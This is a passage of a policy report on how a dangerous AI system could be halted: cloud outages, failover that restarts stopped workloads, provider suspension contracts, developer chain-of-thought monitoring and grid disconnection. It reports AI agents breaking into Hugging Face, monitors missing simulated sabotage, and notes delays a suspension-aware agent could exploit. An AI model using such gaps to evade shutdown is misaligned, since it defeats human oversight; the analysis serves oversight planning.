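In most of these cases, customers lost a service but their own machines kept running. CrowdStrike is the clear exception, because its security software ran at a very low level of the operating system on customers' computers, and a faulty update crashed them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed at startup often could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. An operator with this kind of software on every server could probably stop a fleet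 within minutes, but restarting it would be much harder.

The public impact of an outage is a poor indicator of whether machines stopped. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, ranks a November Microsoft failure first, with at least hundreds of thousands of users affected, including police departments, schools and OpenAI. Users notice immediately when they can't sign in to a service, whether or not the computers behind it are still working.

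### Why a broken control plane is not a halted fleet

Static stability, the AWS design that lets running machines operate independently of the control plane, worked well in October 2025. An error in an address record prevented other systems from finding DynamoDB, a database on which many AWS services depend. For hours, customers in Northern Virginia could not reliably launch virtual machines, but AWS says that those launched earlier stayed healthy throughout.

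The same failure made it harder to stop those machines. AWS's control software holds a "lease" on each physical server, a temporary record that it renews every few minutes by checking the server's state. The checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed from 11:48 p.m. and the leases gradually expired. A server without a lease kept its virtual machines running, but it needed a new lease before those machines could change state. After AWS fixed the database's address at 2:25 a.m., so many servers tried to get leases at once that the lease system stalled. Engineers had no established procedure for this and did not restore all the leases until 5:28 a.m. A customer who wanted to shut down a machine during those 5 hours and 40 minutes might have had to wait.

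Some machines did stop later that morning for a different reason, when faulty health checks led automated systems to terminate them. These machines supported Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs on request. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic over many machines, can remove when such checks fail.

Google's outage followed the same general pattern. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* reports that Google said the main failure did not directly affect existing infrastructure, such as rented machines. Google has promised to make the quota system "fail open", so that requests go through when a check breaks. This is sensible for reliability, but a customer whose quota is zero might regain access if the quota system failed.

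In February 2026, Microsoft cloud customers got errors when they tried to create, delete, start or stop virtual machines, according to a Microsoft notice copied by IsDown (2026). These included the commands an operator would need in an emergency. As engineers repaired the fault, a rush of delayed requests overwhelmed the service that gives identities to cloud resources in two US regions. Customers there had trouble creating, changing or deleting some resources until 06:05 UTC.

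A failure can also lock out the people who would give the commands. These examples come from Microsoft and AWS:

- During the AWS outage, many customers had trouble signing in to the management console for about an hour and a half. They could not open support cases for almost three hours.
- On October 29, 2025, the Azure Front Door failure also slowed the Azure Portal, the website from which customers manage their machines, according to InfoQ (2025). Mintlify (2025) gives 17:26 UTC as the time when Microsoft moved the portal to another route, 101 minutes after the trouble began.
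- On December 8, 2025, an automated system replaced a key that Azure's management gateway was still using. Management operations failed for about three hours in Microsoft's cloud for the US government and nine hours in its cloud for China.
- On December 22, 2025, a service that grants administrators temporary privileges had problems for more than ten hours. An on-call engineer who needed those privileges to stop a machine might not have been able to get them.

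The December 8 failure shows the risk of revoking credentials too broadly. Replacing one central key disabled the system for managing machines in every region of each cloud. Microsoft plans to block anyone from regenerating a key that is in use, but staff might want to regenerate a key because an intruder is using it.

Facebook's 2021 outage was the most complete lockout. According to the company, a command meant to assess the capacity of its internal network disconnected its data centers from one another. A bug in an auditing tool kept it from blocking the command. Facebook's servers for translating names into internet addresses could no longer reach the data centers, so they withdrew their own routes. Engineers could not connect to the data centers remotely, and the failure also broke the internal tools they normally used to fix such problems. Facebook sent people to the sites, but physical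 security slowed them down, and the equipment was hard to modify even in person.

The servers still had power, but Facebook reported that electricity use at individual data centers fell by tens of megawatts, presumably because the servers were no longer handling user requests. A training run that needed only the network links inside one building would not have slowed down for that reason.

Cutting machines off from their control software may not keep a service down. On September 30, 2026, an overloaded control plane left some of Azure's network gateways without the settings they needed to connect customers' offices to the cloud. After trying for about 30 minutes to get the settings, the gateways loaded saved copies and restored the connections, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). Microsoft didn't finish repairing the control plane until almost four hours later.

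Static stability has limits because work that is already running can also depend on shared services. In the Oregon incident, congested links disrupted both the control plane and the data plane for 2 hours and 22 minutes. On September 29, 2026, customers of Azure's OpenAI service in central Sweden had intermittent failures for almost six hours because a service that looks up account information was overloaded. Microsoft does not report any fault in the models. Shutting off a service like that would interrupt many users' access to a model, but the chips and the loaded model would still be available to anyone who could reach them another way.

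An official who wants to stop an AI system should therefore be very reluctant to begin by shutting off the control plane.

### From an accident to a deliberate stop

The outages show that a command can reach a whole fleet in seconds or minutes, but not that an operator could stop every job that quickly. An accident can take down a service by breaking a single shared component, while a deliberate stop has to end the work on each machine and then confirm that it has ended. The sample is also biased toward fast-moving failures, because a bad change caught in the first stage of a release usually causes no large outage and leads to no public post-mortem.

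The same reports contain a better measure of deliberate action, which is how long engineers took to stop the automated process that was doing the damage:

| Process that engineers stopped | Time from first impact |
|---|---|
| Google's faulty quota check, June 2025 | 40 minutes |
| Cloudflare's cleanup task, February 2026 | 50 minutes |
| Azure's gateway updates, September 2026 | 75 minutes |
| Azure's storage security job, February 2026 | 3 h 15 min |

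These companies were using their own staff to stop their own software, which did not interfere with the shutdown. They also had strong commercial reasons to hurry. They spent much of the time noticing the problem and finding its cause. At Cloudflare, engineers became involved after 17 minutes, and one of them shut down the task 33 minutes later.

A planned stop could be faster because the operator would already know the target. But someone would first have to decide that the stop was worth the damage. That decision was easy when the process was plainly breaking customers' websites. OpenAI's responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs in July 2026, even though their control systems apparently worked. A provider that has already identified the jobs and rehearsed the commands could probably stop them within tens of minutes. Without that preparation, several hours is a safer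 assumption, and a control-plane failure could add several more.

Operators could depend less on a working control plane by reversing static stability for the riskiest jobs. Each job would run on a short lease, and software outside the job's control would end the job unless an authorized system renewed the lease. If the operator stopped renewing a ten-minute lease, every copy of the job covered by the system should end within about ten minutes, even if no command could reach the machines.

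Feldgoise and colleagues point to similar safety systems at refineries and chemical plants, which halt processes when conditions become hazardous. In a cloud, such a rule would cause frequent false alarms, since any failure of the renewal system longer than ten minutes would also stop the job. If AWS had applied it to every machine in Northern Virginia in October 2025, an address error in one database could have shut down the whole region. A developer might accept that risk for an experimental training run that saves checkpoints, but a hospital probably would not accept it for patient records.

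## How failover restarts what has been stopped

The software that carries out failover treats a deliberate shutdown like any other failure, and may undo it within minutes.

### Targets that software keeps restoring

Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares the basic mechanism to a thermostat. An operator records a desired state, such as 40 running copies of a model. Programs called controllers keep checking the current state and correct any difference. If someone kills five of the copies, a controller orders five new ones.

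AWS does much the same for rented machines. A customer can put virtual machines in an "Auto Scaling group" and set how many should be running. If a user terminates one by hand, AWS launches a replacement, according to AWS's *Health checks for instances in an Auto Scaling group*. When a machine fails a health check, AWS usually terminates it within a few minutes and creates a new one.

For a training run, the desired state is usually a finished job. If the machines fail, the scheduler can restart the job on others from its latest checkpoint. If no machines are free, the job waits in the queue. Because a power cut doesn't cancel the job, the run may resume by itself when the power returns. To prevent that, staff have to cancel the job in the scheduler.

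The desired number can also change without anyone deciding to change it. An autoscaler raises or lowers it to match demand. The one in Kubernetes runs every 15 seconds by default and uses this formula, given in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*:

new number of copies = current number × (measured load per copy ÷ target load per copy), rounded up

By default, the autoscaler can double the number of copies every 15 seconds, but it removes none until the load has been lower for five minutes.

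### How long detection and replacement take

Kubernetes checks its servers every five seconds, and by default it treats a server as unreachable after 40 seconds without contact (Kubernetes' *Node Status*). It then waits five minutes before starting to move the server's work, in case the server comes back. Amazon's managed version has the same five-minute default, according to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*. A lost server's work therefore restarts elsewhere after about six minutes.

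Larger losses take longer to recover from because Kubernetes limits how fast it moves work. Kubernetes' *Nodes* gives a normal rate of one server every 10 seconds, so moving the work from 1,000 dead servers in a zone would take almost three hours. In a large cluster, the rate drops to one server every 100 seconds if at least 55 percent of a zone's servers, but not all of them, are down. At that rate, 600 dead servers would take nearly 17 hours, so Kubernetes recovers more slowly from a partial cut of this kind than from a complete one. If every server in every zone is unreachable, Kubernetes treats this as a fault in its own connection and moves nothing.

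When a whole region fails, the quickest remedy is to send its users to copies that are already running elsewhere. A common way to do this is to change the internet address that users' computers receive when they look up the service's name. Barr, in *Route 53 Health Check Improvements*, gives a formula for Amazon's version:

failover time = address lifetime + (check interval × failures required)

The address lifetime is how long a computer may reuse an address before looking it up again. Failover takes 150 seconds with the 60-second lifetime that Barr recommends and the default of three failed checks at 30-second intervals. Checking every 10 seconds reduces that to 90 seconds.

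A region that is only partly cut off may keep receiving traffic. Amazon's checkers test a service from several places, and the service counts as healthy if more than 18 percent of the checkers can reach it (AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 determines whether a health check is healthy*).

Some hosted models can move between regions without a change of address. Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS customers use AI models, can send requests to several regions in one part of the world or to commercial AWS regions worldwide, according to *HACO* (2026). The customer chooses which of these to allow, and AWS picks the region.

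### One region loses power

Suppose a company serves a model from three regions, East, Central and West. All the numbers are invented, apart from the default settings described above. Each region runs 40 copies of the model, one per server, and keeps 20 idle servers in reserve. Each copy is handling 60 requests at a time, which is the autoscaler's target, and can handle at most 100. Each region also stores the weights, which a new copy of the model takes five minutes to load. Someone then cuts the power to everything in East.

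| Minutes after the cut | Traffic | Running copies | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | East's 2,400 requests fail | 80 | East's are offline, the other two sets are intact |
| 1:30 | East has failed three checks, so new lookups lead to Central and West | 80 | No change |
| 2:30 | All of East's traffic has moved, and each copy has 90 requests | 80, with 40 more starting | New copies load the weights stored in their own region |
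| 8:00 | Each copy has 60 requests again | 120 | No change |

Central and West each calculate 40 × (90 ÷ 60) = 60 copies, which is exactly what their servers can hold. Eight minutes after the cut, the company has as many copies running as before. When power returns to East, the controllers there still have a target of 40, so they start 40 copies from East's stored weights. Traffic moves back to East, and Central and West return to 40 copies each.

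Uber has come close to these times with ordinary web services. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real failover on January 26, 2026. The extra capacity was ready in about eight minutes, and important services that had to move without interruption did so within 15 minutes. At Uber, though, staff decide when to start a failover, and software then carries it out.

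OpenAI has been slower to redirect traffic. On July 19, 2026, one region lost a database replica during maintenance, and automatic failover moved too little traffic away. Engineers began redirecting traffic by hand after about 38 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). Four days later, a supplier's faulty network maintenance disrupted another region's traffic, and engineers took about 65 minutes to start moving it (OpenAI, 2026). The company plans to automate more of this work, which would make ChatGPT more reliable but give officials less time to stop the other regions before traffic moves.

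### Setting the number to zero first

Suppose the operator first sets the desired number to zero in all three regions. The controllers remove the copies, which takes about 30 seconds with Kubernetes' default grace period. If the autoscaler's minimum is above zero, the autoscaler stops adjusting the desired number until a person changes either that number or the minimum. Two minutes later, the operator cuts the power to East. Users' requests may still go to Central and West, but no copies are running there and none start. When East's power returns, no copies start there either, and all three sets of weights survive.

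If the operator cuts East's power first, it may be too late to set East's target to zero, because East's control plane is probably in East and has lost power too. Central and West can still stop on command, but East's old target of 40 remains on its disks and can take effect when the power comes back. Setting only East's target to zero doesn't work well either, because East's traffic still moves to the other two regions, which grow to 60 copies each.

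Other software can also overwrite a zero. Many teams keep the desired number of copies in a configuration file, and Kubernetes restores that number whenever someone applies a change from the file. A program that manages GitLab's developer tools on Kubernetes also replaced zeros that staff had set by hand, until GitLab made the change described in *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero*.

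To free capacity in a failover, Uber's software sets the number of copies of less important services to zero, blocks connections to them and locks their settings against other changes so that they stay off. During the January failover, services that Uber had marked for termination stayed off for about 17 hours, until staff started the return to normal.

Pausing the automation is riskier than changing its target. AWS customers can suspend the launch and replacement of machines (AWS's *Why didn’t Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling stop an unhealthy instance?*), but the old target still applies when they resume. Changes can also build up during a pause. In March 2026, a protective mechanism had paused part of the software that assigns OpenAI's computing capacity to models, while other programs kept adding changes to the queue. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several groups of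 machines out of service, causing about 30 minutes of errors (OpenAI, 2026). After a shutdown, such a backlog could also restart copies, so staff should clear the queue before they lift a pause.

### When failover doesn't work

If West loses power as well, Central handles all 7,200 requests with 60 copies, which is 120 requests per copy. The autoscaler calculates that Central needs 120 copies, but Central has only 60 servers. At least 1,200 requests wait or fail.

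Retries add to the overload. If users' software tries each failed request up to two more times, Central receives about 13,300 attempts for every 6,000 it can serve. It may then use some of its computing on requests that users have already abandoned. In April 2026, a brief disruption exposed a lack of spare capacity in the OpenAI system that authorizes ChatGPT requests, and the system's own retries, caching and routing made the resulting overload worse (OpenAI, 2026).

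Central's 60 copies keep running at full capacity throughout the overload.

Failover can also fail when regions depend on a shared component that none of them can replace. After a power failure at a cloud provider's data center in December 2024, several OpenAI products had error rates above 90 percent. OpenAI kept copies of its databases around the world, but switching a whole region's databases to those copies required manual work by the cloud provider. ChatGPT's full recovery took 7 hours and 40 minutes and came only after the provider had restored the region (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI's text completions service was unaffected, so at least some of OpenAI's models were still serving requests.

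Competitors can share a dependency too. The Microsoft outage that affected OpenAI in November 2026 also affected Anthropic, as Haranas notes.

### Does the chip shortage make large models easier to halt?

Most web services run on ordinary processors, which every large cloud has many of. Each copy of a large model needs several AI chips, so a shortage of those chips should make the model harder to restart elsewhere.

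Some evidence supports this. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS had largely sold its big blocks of committed capacity through 2027 (InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved*, 2026). Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reports that Nvidia's supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand next year. Amazon is also reportedly receiving Nvidia racks that it has no electricity to run (TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*, 2026), so those racks can't take over anyone's work.

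An OpenAI outage in June 2025 is more direct evidence. A routine update disconnected many of the company's AI servers from the network. OpenAI shifted work to the remaining servers and kept errors at about 5 percent for the first two hours, but at the worst point about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests failed. Full recovery took more than 15 hours and depended on repairing the disconnected servers (OpenAI). The company evidently didn't have enough spare chips to replace them.

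However, AWS still reserves some capacity for customers without long-term commitments, including Bedrock users. The shortage may also be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late 2026.

The spare capacity available for failover also depends on the time of day. *SkyWalker* (2025) describes providers that give each region enough chips for its own busiest hours, which leaves some idle when local demand is low. It proposes sharing traffic between regions so that a provider can buy fewer chips. A provider that did this would have less idle capacity for failover, but it would already have the software to move requests out of a region that someone had shut down.

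AI companies can also make room by interrupting less urgent work. During a failover, Uber evicts analytics and AI training jobs to make space for services that customers use. If OpenAI lost a third of the chips that serve users, it could in principle replace them with chips it uses for research.

Ordinary services can't always find room elsewhere either. Bansal and colleagues write that no large cloud provider can guarantee Uber the several hundred thousand processor cores it would need within minutes. Raising a customer's quota can take days. Uber's system excludes services that need GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells, so its fast failover in January is weak evidence about how quickly large models can fail over.

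The shortage probably makes it easier to shrink a large AI service. It should also help delay a frontier training run, which can't resume elsewhere without thousands of free chips in one place. It helps much less in stopping a model completely, because a copy that needs eight chips can restart wherever one suitable server is free, and its operator can free one by stopping other work.

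## When cloud providers may suspend a customer

A cloud provider can usually stop a customer's machines without the customer's help. Its right to do so depends first on their contract. Standard contracts give the provider wide discretion, but the largest AI customers can negotiate much of it away.

### Standard contracts

The standard customer agreement from AWS (2026), last updated on June 1, lets the company suspend some or all of a customer's services "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party. An AI agent breaking into hospitals from AWS machines would clearly qualify, and AWS would not have to establish whether anyone intended the attack. An apparently older version, copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lacks the word "reasonably" and allows suspension for any breach, not just a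 material one. The current wording gives customers a little more room to object, though probably only after the suspension.

Microsoft's clause is narrower. The Microsoft Cloud Agreement, in a copy published by the reseller Summit 7, lets the company suspend an online service while a customer is violating the acceptable use policy, which lists what customers must not do.

Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google normally gives a customer the chance to correct a violation before suspending the project, which is the container that holds the customer's machines, storage and permissions. If the project's owner doesn't correct the violation, Google may suspend the project and everything running in it. In a security emergency, Google may do this without warning.

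The neocloud CoreWeave may immediately suspend reserved machines for a material violation under its *Terms of Service* (2022). Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) also lets the company act against harmful uses that the policy doesn't specifically describe.

| Standard terms | Main grounds | Notice | What the provider can suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Security risk, possible liability, suspected fraud, material breach, unpaid bills, insolvency | At the moment of suspension | Any part or all of the services |
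| Microsoft | Violation of the acceptable use policy, or no response to an infringement claim | "When reasonable" | An online service |
| Google Cloud | Violation of terms or policy; unpaid bills or suspected fraud | Normally a warning first, none in a security emergency | A user, a project or a whole billing account |
| CoreWeave | Material violation of the terms; unpaid bills | Immediate for a violation | Reserved machines, or the account if bills are unpaid |

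The meaning of "suspend" varies among these contracts. Google shuts down the workloads in a suspended project but keeps the project for nine months before marking it for deletion. If Google disables one project owner's account and another owner is still active, the project keeps running. AWS's clause lets it suspend the customer's right to use the services but doesn't specify what happens to machines already running.

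Under the standard terms, a provider faces little liability for a mistaken suspension. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for the unavailability of its services, and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. A customer whose business lost $50 million during a wrongful suspension might recover very little of it. AWS can also keep charging fees during the suspension.

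### What the largest AI customers negotiate

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, starts from the opposite position. CoreWeave may not suspend OpenAI's service for any reason outside a short list of exceptions:

- a court order, subpoena or law enforcement order expressly requires it
- a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand
- OpenAI asks for the suspension or agrees to a planned outage
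- an event beyond CoreWeave's control, such as a power failure, interrupts the service
- OpenAI fails to pay fees that it does not dispute

The list does not include a dangerous AI system. Even unlawful use of the machines by OpenAI does not give CoreWeave the right to end the contract. CoreWeave's only remedy is indemnification, meaning OpenAI covers CoreWeave's costs when other people bring claims. If a court orders a suspension, CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately where the law allows, help OpenAI challenge the order if OpenAI wishes, and use its best efforts to restore service.

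Suppose OpenAI's agents were attacking hospitals from CoreWeave's machines and nobody at OpenAI answered the phone. CoreWeave would have to wait for an order or risk breaking its contract. The contract's cap on damages does not cover willful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a deliberate suspension qualifies. But OpenAI would find it very awkward to sue a supplier for stopping an attack on hospitals. The clause probably matters more when the evidence is ambiguous and CoreWeave's lawyers have to consider the consequences of a false alarm.

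CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta gives the provider much more freedom. CoreWeave may suspend Meta's service at its "sole discretion", and without liability, to protect its own or its suppliers' systems. But that ground for suspension doesn't mention harm to anyone else, so an agent that attacked only outsiders might not trigger it.

SpaceX's rights over Anthropic are less clear. Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity (Fortune, 2026), but the press release announcing the deal contained no such clause. SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by Willison, mentions only that either company may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Musk later called the deal a six-month lease, but *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* (The Standard) reports that this isn't in the filing either.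 Ninety days is far too long to wait in an emergency, so SpaceX would need a separate emergency clause in the contract to suspend Anthropic in time.

These examples are a reason not to assume that AWS's standard terms apply unchanged to Anthropic, one of its largest customers.

### Landlords, resellers and separate clouds

A colocation landlord controls power and access but not the tenant's software. Agreements vary, but landlords commonly reserve the right to enter a tenant's area in an emergency. They can also usually cut power or bar access if the tenant doesn't pay or its equipment endangers the building. A clause written for physical hazards, such as overheating batteries, may not cover a server that works normally but runs dangerous software.

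Under a contract clause collected in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses*, AWS may immediately suspend a reseller's accounts that a customer uses. AWS then notifies the reseller, which alone is responsible for telling the customer, so the people who understand the workload may be the last to hear about the suspension.

A reseller acting alone may have only an imprecise way to stop a customer's work. Google's support staff will not give resellers access to a customer's project, even when the reseller manages the billing account. The reseller can still disable billing, which normally stops the project's paid services, but it can't stop one dangerous job and leave the rest running.

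Providers also run some regions as separate clouds. AWS GovCloud, built for US government agencies and their contractors, has its own accounts and credentials, and AWS staffs it with US citizens. In China, local companies operate the AWS and Microsoft clouds. An engineer who can suspend a customer in Virginia may be unable to suspend the same customer in GovCloud or Beijing. Suspending a customer everywhere might therefore require several teams and, in China, another company.

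### Who decides inside a provider

The contracts give the company the power to suspend a customer but don't specify which employee may use it. Google Cloud has a dedicated team of engineers and security experts for abuse cases, and tries to keep its interventions from affecting customers' critical work. Large providers also have engineers on call at all hours, and an incident commander coordinates them in a serious outage. The commander can typically order a technical fix in the middle of the night, but lawyers and senior executives would probably want a say in cutting off a customer worth billions of dollars.

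A mistaken suspension may take longer to correct at night. Google usually answers appeals within two business days, so a customer wrongly suspended on a Friday evening could wait until Tuesday unless it has a faster way to reach the company.

Whoever decides will have limited information about what the customer is running. OpenAI, for example, rents physical servers ("bare metal") from CoreWeave and installs and manages its own software on them. CoreWeave may collect operating statistics, such as error rates and capacity use, but only if they don't reveal OpenAI's data, and it generally may not look at the data itself. A model planning an attack could produce much the same statistics as one answering customers' questions.

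Google's examples of abuse include stolen credentials, malware, phishing and alerts about cryptocurrency mining. A rogue AI agent might be flagged for one of these, but it would look to the provider like an ordinary intruder. The provider would probably need the developer or a victim to tell it that an AI system was responsible. CoreWeave's standard terms do allow it to read customers' information to protect public safety, but its contract with OpenAI does not include that right.

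### How quickly providers have acted

The best-known suspension was that of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account the following night. The suspension took Parler offline. Parler sued, and on January 21, after the site had been offline for ten days, a federal judge declined to order AWS to restore the service.

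| Customer | Trigger | Time from trigger to suspension | What the provider cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler (AWS, 2021) | AWS's notice after weeks of complaints about violent posts | A little over a day | The whole account |
| Nayara Energy (Microsoft, 2025) | European Union sanctions | 4 days | Email and other office services |
| Israeli military unit (Microsoft, 2025) | News report on mass surveillance | 50 days | Some storage and AI services |
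| Railway (Google Cloud, 2026) | Automated action, in error | No warning | Everything on the production account |

Nayara is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions on it on July 18, 2025. India did not recognize the sanctions, but Microsoft cut off Nayara's services, including email, because of them on July 22. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services by July 30.

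The Israeli case took much longer because Microsoft investigated first. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review, which relied on its own business records, not the customer's content. On September 25 it announced that it had disabled specific services. By then, according to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data elsewhere. An AI agent that expected a suspension could also use such a delay.

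None of those three customers was an immediate technical danger, so the times reflect how long the companies chose to take. The fastest of the four suspensions, that of Railway, was a mistake. Railway hosts other firms' applications, partly on Google's cloud. According to Khanduri and De Arkland's *Incident Report* (2026), an automated action by Google wrongly suspended Railway's production account on May 19, along with many others. Google gave Railway no advance warning and had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) reported on it that month.

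Railway's monitoring triggered an alert at 22:10 UTC. Its staff filed an urgent ticket with Google at 22:22, contacted their account manager, and regained access to the account at 22:29. But the machines were still stopped and the disks were unavailable. Google's network and Railway's own systems then had to come back in stages, and the outage lasted about eight hours. The alert came on a Tuesday afternoon in California, so Google's quick reply is weak evidence that it would respond as fast on a Sunday night.

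Railway's machines at AWS and in its own facilities kept running, but they began to become unreachable at 22:35 because the software that directed traffic to them depended on Google's cloud. Suspending one account therefore made Railway's service unreachable at all three suppliers, although it stopped the computing only at Google. Railway is removing that dependency, so a similar suspension would have less effect.

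No cloud provider appears to have publicly suspended a leading AI developer in 2026. Railway's case shows that a provider's software can take a substantial customer offline without anyone making a decision about that customer. It doesn't show that a provider would deliberately cut off one of the few developers that buy a large share of its chips.

### How developers stop their own models

A developer can stop its own work without permission and knows far more than its cloud provider about what is running. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI rewrote its rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its summary of the changes does not identify who has those powers.

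The new process depends on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an AI system reads the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation, and whenever its stronger Astra models use tools for any purpose. When the monitor detects dangerous behavior, it automatically pages researchers and security engineers. The most severe alerts start the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm.

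The rule changes what happens when nobody is sure. If the alert on July 19 had paged staff immediately and been rated most severe, the rule's deadline for a pause would have fallen about five hours before OpenAI began stopping the runs. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

But the rule might not have helped with the June 27 warning, because staff examined it and saw no need to stop. Responders today could make the same mistake within their half hour.

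OpenAI wants shutdown to be automatic in severe cases, which would remove that human check. In August this was still a goal, and the company was building toward a system with several levels of response. An automatic shutdown wouldn't have to wait for a person to wake up and read the alert, but false alarms would also stop expensive runs.

A monitor that misses an attack can't trigger a shutdown. Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether AI monitors can catch sabotage than on automatic shutdown. According to Axios, the company ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, in work connected with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. Newer monitors may do better, but with results like these, a developer would still need people and outside companies that can order a shutdown for reasons other than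 a monitor's alert.

### What a suspension would cost the provider

Lost revenue is an obvious reason for a provider to hesitate before suspending a customer. Anthropic has committed to spend $100 billion with AWS over ten years, according to the Associated Press' *AI startup Anthropic commits $100 billion to Amazon's AWS* (2026). That averages about $27 million a day. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is worth about $41 million a day at its full rate of $1.25 billion a month. Under the CoreWeave contract, OpenAI generally stops paying for services during a suspension, unless its own breach was the sole cause of a legal order or a regulator's demand.

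A day's fees are small compared with the damage a large cyberattack could do. The fear of losing the customer altogether probably deters providers more. One Railway customer told InfoQ's readers of an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud the day after the outage, and Railway plans to use Google only as a backup for the systems that carry its customers' traffic. An AI developer that lost its chips over a false alarm would have good reason to do the same, and other customers would notice.

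Developers also have commercial reasons to delay a shutdown, but they don't always act on them. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models after the July incident, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. But it paused after the damage had become public, when it is much easier to accept an interruption to training than in the first hour of an incident, when it is still unclear what is happening.

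Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the companies will not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown in the United States is through the courts, which takes time. A willing provider can act first and let the customer sue afterwards, as AWS did with Parler. AWS's standard terms allow it to end a customer's contract immediately to comply with a government request, so a phone call from an official could be enough. Under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, a suspension requires a formal order or binding demand unless OpenAI itself asks for it. The two companies could make that exception much more useful by agreeing in advance who at OpenAI may request a suspension and whom to call at CoreWeave, including at night.

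## Cutting the grid supply

If neither the developer nor the cloud provider stops a dangerous system, an official may turn to the electric utility. A utility can cut off a large data center without knowing what software it runs. However, a site with working generators keeps computing after the grid supply ends. Legislators also wrote the main disconnection powers for electricity shortages, not dangerous AI systems.

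### Who can open the breakers

A grid operator balances supply and demand across a region. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does this for most of Texas, and PJM does it for 13 mid-Atlantic and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Utilities such as Dominion Energy in Northern Virginia, not the grid operators, own the power lines and most of the breakers at the substations that feed data centers.

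A grid operator therefore orders a disconnection and a utility carries it out. Under US reliability standards, the utility must follow the order unless doing so would be impossible, unsafe or illegal. Data centers have no such duty. PJM notes that they don't register with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the rules for the high-voltage grid, and aren't subject to its standards.

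This may change soon. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes draft NERC rules that would require the owners and operators of computing sites to register if a site draws at least 50 megawatts and connects at 100 kilovolts or more. In an AI emergency, officials could also use the register to find out which company runs each large site.

The grid operator's control room typically orders a cut by calling the utility's control room, where a dispatcher repeats the instruction back to avoid mistakes. The dispatcher then sends a remote command to the breakers. The times below are rough estimates, except the breaker's operating time.

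| Step | Likely time |
|---|---|
| Grid operator gives the order and the utility repeats it | A few minutes |
| Dispatcher identifies the right breakers and warns the customer | Minutes with a prepared list, perhaps an hour without one |
| Breaker interrupts the current | 0.03 to 0.05 seconds |
| Dispatcher confirms that the site has stopped drawing power | Under a minute |
| Crew drives to the substation, if the remote command fails | An hour or more |

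The breaker time comes from a line fault in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, when Dominion's equipment cut off the damaged line within two to three cycles of alternating current. The event also gives some idea of how fast a control room can work. Dominion connected a voltage-lowering device called a reactor, probably by remote command, about two and a half minutes after data centers began dropping off the grid.

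Dominion's dispatchers were handling a familiar kind of problem on their own equipment. No utility appears to have publicly reported cutting off a large AI campus in an emergency, so the full sequence could take longer than estimated.

### What Texas Senate Bill 6 requires

Texas has the most detailed law on disconnecting data centers, Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. Its supporters wanted to avoid a repeat of Winter Storm Uri in 2021. Millions of households lost power in that storm and at least 246 people died, while some industrial sites kept their power, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*.

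People often call the law a "kill switch", but the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* contains four separate powers that cover different customers.

| Power | Customers covered | What they must do | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory curtailment | Those connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial and gas sites | Accept a cut during firm load shedding | None specified |
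| Backup order | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts whose backup can supply at least half their demand | Run the backup or reduce demand | "Reasonable notice" that an order may come |
| Paid reduction | Volunteers of at least 75 megawatts | Reduce demand until the emergency ends | At least 24 hours |
| Co-location conditions | New sites above 75 megawatts that share a connection with an existing power plant | Meet conditions that regulators set | Depends on the case |

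Mandatory curtailment comes closest to a kill switch. Firm load shedding is a last resort in which utilities cut off customers to keep the whole grid from failing. Before a new customer connects, its utility must have a plan for curtailing it and install any equipment the plan requires. The utility must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible", so it can presumably act alone if the customer doesn't respond.

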